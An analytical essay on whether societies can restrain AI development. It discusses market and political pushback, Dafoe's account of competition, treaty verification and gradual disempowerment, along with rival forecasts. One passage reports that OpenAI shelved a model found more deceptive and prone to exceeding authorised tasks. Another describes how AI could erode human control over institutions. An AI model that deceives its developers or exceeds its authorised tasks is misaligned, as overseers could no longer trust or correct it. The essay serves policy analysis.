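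The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the European Union had postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay may show the industry's influence, though a government can also delay a rule because nobody is ready to apply it.

### What has pushed back

The most immediate threat to the AI industry is that investors could stop providing the new money it needs every year. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by 5.5%. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data centre construction. The PHLX index of chip makers fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

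A fall in share prices makes it more expensive to raise money, but it does not cancel existing orders, and the companies involved still had large profits from other businesses. Their spending plans for 2027 and 2028 will be better evidence of momentum. If shares stay low and the companies keep building at the same rate, the industry has more momentum than its dependence on investors suggests.

Opposition to data centres is more local. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned in the 2026 midterm elections on job losses and on electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but it thought strong federal legislation had become much more likely.

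How much a local victory achieves depends on what people want to control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that a person can have it at one level and lack it at another. A town that turns away a data centre controls its own land, and perhaps its water and electricity, but not whether the company builds the same centre in the next county. London's parishes had more effect on electricity because national law gave each of them a say, so the companies could not avoid them by going elsewhere.

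A company can also restrain itself. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

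OpenAI's decision to give up a finished product counts against the view that competition makes all restraint impossible, because doing so costs money and lets competitors get ahead. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision changed which model customers received and delayed it by weeks. It does not show that OpenAI would accept a year's delay, or that it could do so without losing its customers to a company with lower standards.

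### Dafoe on competition

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has an explanation for why restraint is so difficult. In 2015 he complained that scholars used the label "technological determinism" mainly to dismiss arguments they disliked. He thought the label covered several different claims, some of them sound. He went through the main claims again in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, by then working at Google DeepMind.

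| Claim | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technological politics | People build their aims into designs, which then affect how others behave | Straight Paris boulevards that let cavalry reach rioters |
| Technological momentum | Past investment makes a system hard to redirect | American cities that spread out around the car |
| Unintended consequences | Societies drift because nobody foresees what new technologies will do | Winner's image of a sea of unintended consequences |
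| Long-run trends | Technology becomes more powerful in roughly the same order, whatever individuals want | Coal power before nuclear power |

Dafoe's central point is that constructivism and determinism suit different scales. A sociologist who studies how a team designed a bicycle can correctly observe people arguing, changing their minds and choosing, while a historian who compares societies over centuries can also correctly observe that buildings get taller and transport gets faster almost everywhere.

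He compares the two groups to scientists who study water. Some explain its movements by the wind, and others by stones people throw in. Another notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The others would be wrong to dismiss this pattern just because nobody knows how the Moon could pull on water, but the one who noticed it would still have to look for a mechanism.

Dafoe's own mechanism is military and economic competition. A group may live however it likes for a while, but it needs resources to last and spread, and other groups want them too. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, its neighbours can either copy it or risk losing land, trade or independence. After enough time, the groups that remain are mostly those that adopted the technology. Dafoe writes that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through" the door, in reply to some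 historians who say that technology only opens it and leaves people free to stay outside.

People often adopt a technology before a rival attacks or outsells them. Dafoe compares this to the wind tunnel, which lets engineers discard a bad wing without crashing an aeroplane. Similarly, a general who imagines losing the next war can discard a bad weapon before fighting it. Dafoe treats this as one case of a broader theory in which different pressures select among technologies. Where military and economic pressure is weak, local tastes and meanings may determine which technologies people adopt, so the theory can accommodate the constructivists' account of the bicycle.

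Japan is his main example. In his account, the Tokugawa rulers brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, until people largely forgot how. This lasted about 200 years. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and demanded that Japan open its ports. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry. Japan could refuse the technology only until a stronger power arrived. Being surrounded by sea probably lengthened that period, since a country with a land border would have felt the pressure sooner.

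The Japanese case shows that the mechanism can work, but Dafoe was looking for a society that had refused a useful technology and later suffered for it. A fair test would also count societies that refused one and suffered little. Dafoe acknowledges another difficulty, this one with the idea that people respond to imagined competition. If no rival is in sight, a historian could equally well say that leaders adopted a weapon because they admired military greatness.

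The mechanism also applies much more to some uses of AI than to others. A country may lose power if it falls behind in automated warfare or scientific research, but probably not if it restricts AI companions for children.

### When restraint can hold

Competition selects among groups only when refusing a technology puts a group at a disadvantage. A law can remove that disadvantage within one country. If every hospital must have a doctor approve an AI diagnosis, no hospital can gain by leaving the doctor out. But a national law doesn't bind foreign competitors, so it is less secure where customers can buy from abroad than where the service has to be local, as with hospitals and taxis.

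Countries have no government above them, so an agreement between them has to make cheating unattractive, and this takes better inspections when the technology is more useful. Suppose that secretly breaking the agreement is worth 10 to a country if nobody notices, and leaves it 15 worse off if its rival finds out and stops complying too. If p is the chance of being caught, the country gains on average from cheating when 10(1 − p) is more than 15p, which means when p is below 40%. If the technology is so powerful that undetected cheating is worth 60, the chance of detection has to be above 80% to deter it.

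Arms control has followed this pattern in at least two cases. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which rivals could detect from far away, and the United States and the Soviet Union stopped them. The 1972 convention against biological weapons did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large programme in breach of it.

AI has something in common with both. The largest data centres are hard to hide. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated the computing equipment at the biggest one, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts. But an inspector outside the building cannot see what the computers are doing. Epoch also estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year, so a limit based on the amount of computing would need frequent tightening. Only a few countries can build the most capable models, which makes an agreement easier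 to reach.

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by getting round it, and a rule that only some countries adopt may leave the others richer and stronger. These incentives are a good reason to expect pressure on any agreement, but they do not show that every agreement must fail. Even a temporary one could help with the difficulty Collingridge identified by giving people time to learn about AI.

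### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose influence over society without any AI system seizing power, a forecast that depends on the kind of competition Dafoe describes. Their premise is that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work and spending. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Because companies need people as workers and customers, the economy mostly produces what people want without anyone planning it.

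They then argue that AI differs from earlier machines. A person using a calculator still had to decide what to calculate, but AI could eventually do nearly every mental task better and more cheaply than people. Companies and governments that keep people in charge would then fall behind competitors that don't. As institutions need people less, people lose influence over them, including deliberate influence such as strikes, which achieve little if the employer can run the factory without the strikers.

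The argument is clearest for governments. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxing people's work and spending. A policy that makes people 10% less productive costs it about $8 billion, so it has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI companies later pay $80 billion of the same total, the policy costs only about $2 billion. Governments also depend on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated forces would not have to worry about that.

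Kulveit and colleagues cite research on a comparable case, "rentier states", which get much of their money from sources such as oil. These states need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. But oil does not have this effect everywhere. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Institutions built while a state depended on its citizens may survive long afterwards, although this is untested in an economy that needs hardly any human labour.

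Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for instance, people who live on those payments have less influence over the state, and the state has more influence over them. Companies can also use their profits to lobby governments and shape public opinion.

In a mild outcome, people might become richer while controlling a shrinking part of the economy. In the worst case, AI companies would bid up the price of land and energy until people could not afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this. They suggest measuring it, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems.

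The American economy still needs its workers. HRD America reported that unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000 that month. According to Fortune, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or roughly one for every 800 American workers. That count leaves out any jobs that companies chose not to create because of AI, and it relies on employers' own explanations for the layoffs.

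These figures do not refute the forecast. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by economists' simulations, in which wages rise for years as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI has taken over all of them. We would expect high employment in 2026 under this model, but also if the forecast were wrong.

The election results are better evidence about politics. Transformer found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups in favour of safety did well. If AI wealth already gave its owners reliable influence over voters, the opposite should have happened. But the argument depends mainly on voters no longer earning most of the country's income, which has not happened yet, so these results are only an early test.

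The strongest evidence against gradual disempowerment would be a country where labour's share of income had fallen a long way, say from 60% to 40%, while citizens kept their rights, services and influence over the government. That would show that institutions can serve people without needing them. If AI instead became better than people at most office work but labour's share stayed near 60% for a decade, the argument's mistake would be its earlier claim that institutions will stop needing people.

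### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer a rival forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change a great deal, but slowly. By "normal" they mean that people will absorb AI as they absorbed electricity and the internet, with time to notice problems and keep control.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out the steps in their argument. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations then change their procedures, staffing and rules to use them well. Suppose that for software that reads medical scans, these steps take two, two, three and eight years, or 15 years in total. Even if a breakthrough reduced the first step to nothing, the process would still take 13 years, because most of the delay is in the hospital.

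The later steps also feed back into the earlier ones, because developers learn from what goes wrong in use. According to the essay, a system that has never left the laboratory would lack much of what it needed to be effective in the world. This directly challenges forecasts in which a company builds a vastly superhuman AI in isolation and the world finds out afterwards.

Narayanan's main analogy, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, is the electrification of factories. Many owners began by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor and changed little else. The bigger gains came decades later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. On this view, an office that adds an AI assistant to its old procedures is like the factory with one large motor.

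Progress in 2026 has most weakened the idea that invention depends on use. METR reported in November that AI could succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. That length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. AI systems also proved major theorems, including one on 3-SAT, inside the companies that built them. AI is now contributing to mathematics and AI research, which need much less contact with the outside world than medicine does.

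Adoption has been uneven, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. GitHub could rewrite its own software in months because it needed nobody else's permission and could test whether the result worked. By contrast, a hospital that wanted to rely on Microsoft's diagnostic AI would have to settle who orders the tests and who is responsible for a mistake, even though Microsoft reported in October 2026 that the system had correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, against 36% for physicians. California's ban on driverless cars on freeways shows that a regulator can slow even a popular technology.

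*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 rebuttal by oliviahelens, accepts that adoption is slow in fields where mistakes are dangerous but argues that the essay it answers understates how much AI will change. An event in December 2026 supports part of this criticism. Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The discovery led both companies to move up their own switch to newer standards, even though no customer had used the models for this purpose and no organisation had rearranged its work around them.

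The companies had told the American government before they told the public, and safer standards already existed, so people had time to respond. The danger was slow adoption, because everyone who used the weaker methods had to replace them, and large organisations replace their software slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the slowness of institutions mainly as protection against AI. It does protect people from harmful new technology, but it leaves them exposed when the new technology is the remedy, as the safer standards were here.

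A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, explains that the argument's policy conclusion applies to laws that assume a sudden arrival of superhuman AI, not to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about adoption if hospitals, courts or banks handed most of their important decisions to AI within two or three years of AI becoming able to make them. Serious damage from an unreleased model would count against the claim that effects depend on use. The cryptography finding came close to this, although the companies reported no immediate threat to the public.

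### How societies might push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects that forecasts of gradual disempowerment leave out how people would respond. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only positive feedback, in which each loss of influence makes the next one easier, while real societies also produce negative feedback. When people lose their jobs or autonomy, they form unions and parties, break machines, or vote for someone who promises to stop the losses.

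Several processes could cause this. People act on their beliefs about AI even when those beliefs are wrong, just as a false rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. For example, companies may blame AI for layoffs that have other causes, and the public may then turn against it. Threatening people's freedom can also make them want to defend it. Others will become attached to AI companions or earn their living from the industry, and may defend AI just as strongly. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

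Jedlička's main new idea is the "social singularity". A technological singularity is a supposed point at which AI starts to improve so quickly that ordinary forecasts fail. A social singularity is a sudden change in society caused by people expecting that point to arrive. It could come first and even prevent the technological one. If people believed a prediction that AI will take over, they might therefore act to stop the takeover, and the prediction would turn out false.

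Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They discuss laws, taxes and cultural movements that could protect people's influence, and explain why they expect competition to wear these down. They also suggest that governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest. The disagreement is therefore over whether resistance would work, and Jedlička's own examples are not encouraging. The Luddites attacked textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, but Jedlička says the direct effects were often short-lived. The American farmers who dug ditches to trap cars also lost, although carmakers then built something that suited them better.

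Resistance has succeeded more often when people could bargain. Jedlička mentions the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. They had a union, and the studios still needed scripts. This fits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because people can resist most effectively while others still need their work. If so, a backlash would have a much better chance while most people still had jobs than after they had lost them.

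By late 2026 there were signs of an early backlash. Besides the campaigns over data centres, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, as *Reason* reported in November. The bill had not become law. President Trump, whose signature most bills would need, told foreign leaders that month that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. People had not been passive, but they had not yet changed the overall course of development.

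Jedlička's account is difficult to disprove because it allows for revolt, reform, suppression or a long period with none of these. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. The account would be hard to defend if AI took over a large share of paid work in several democracies and, after two or three elections, no organised opposition had changed how companies or governments used AI.

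The paper also predicts that regions will diverge, because Europe, China and the United States have different laws and institutions. Dafoe, by contrast, would expect regions that hold back to lose out to their competitors. Which of them is right depends on how much growth a region gives up by holding back. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 2% a year because it keeps people in charge of most decisions. If the other grows by 3%, it will be about 21% larger after 20 years, and the slower country could probably accept that. If the other grows by 10%, it will be more than four times as large, and the slower country will be in much the same position as Japan when Perry's ships arrived.
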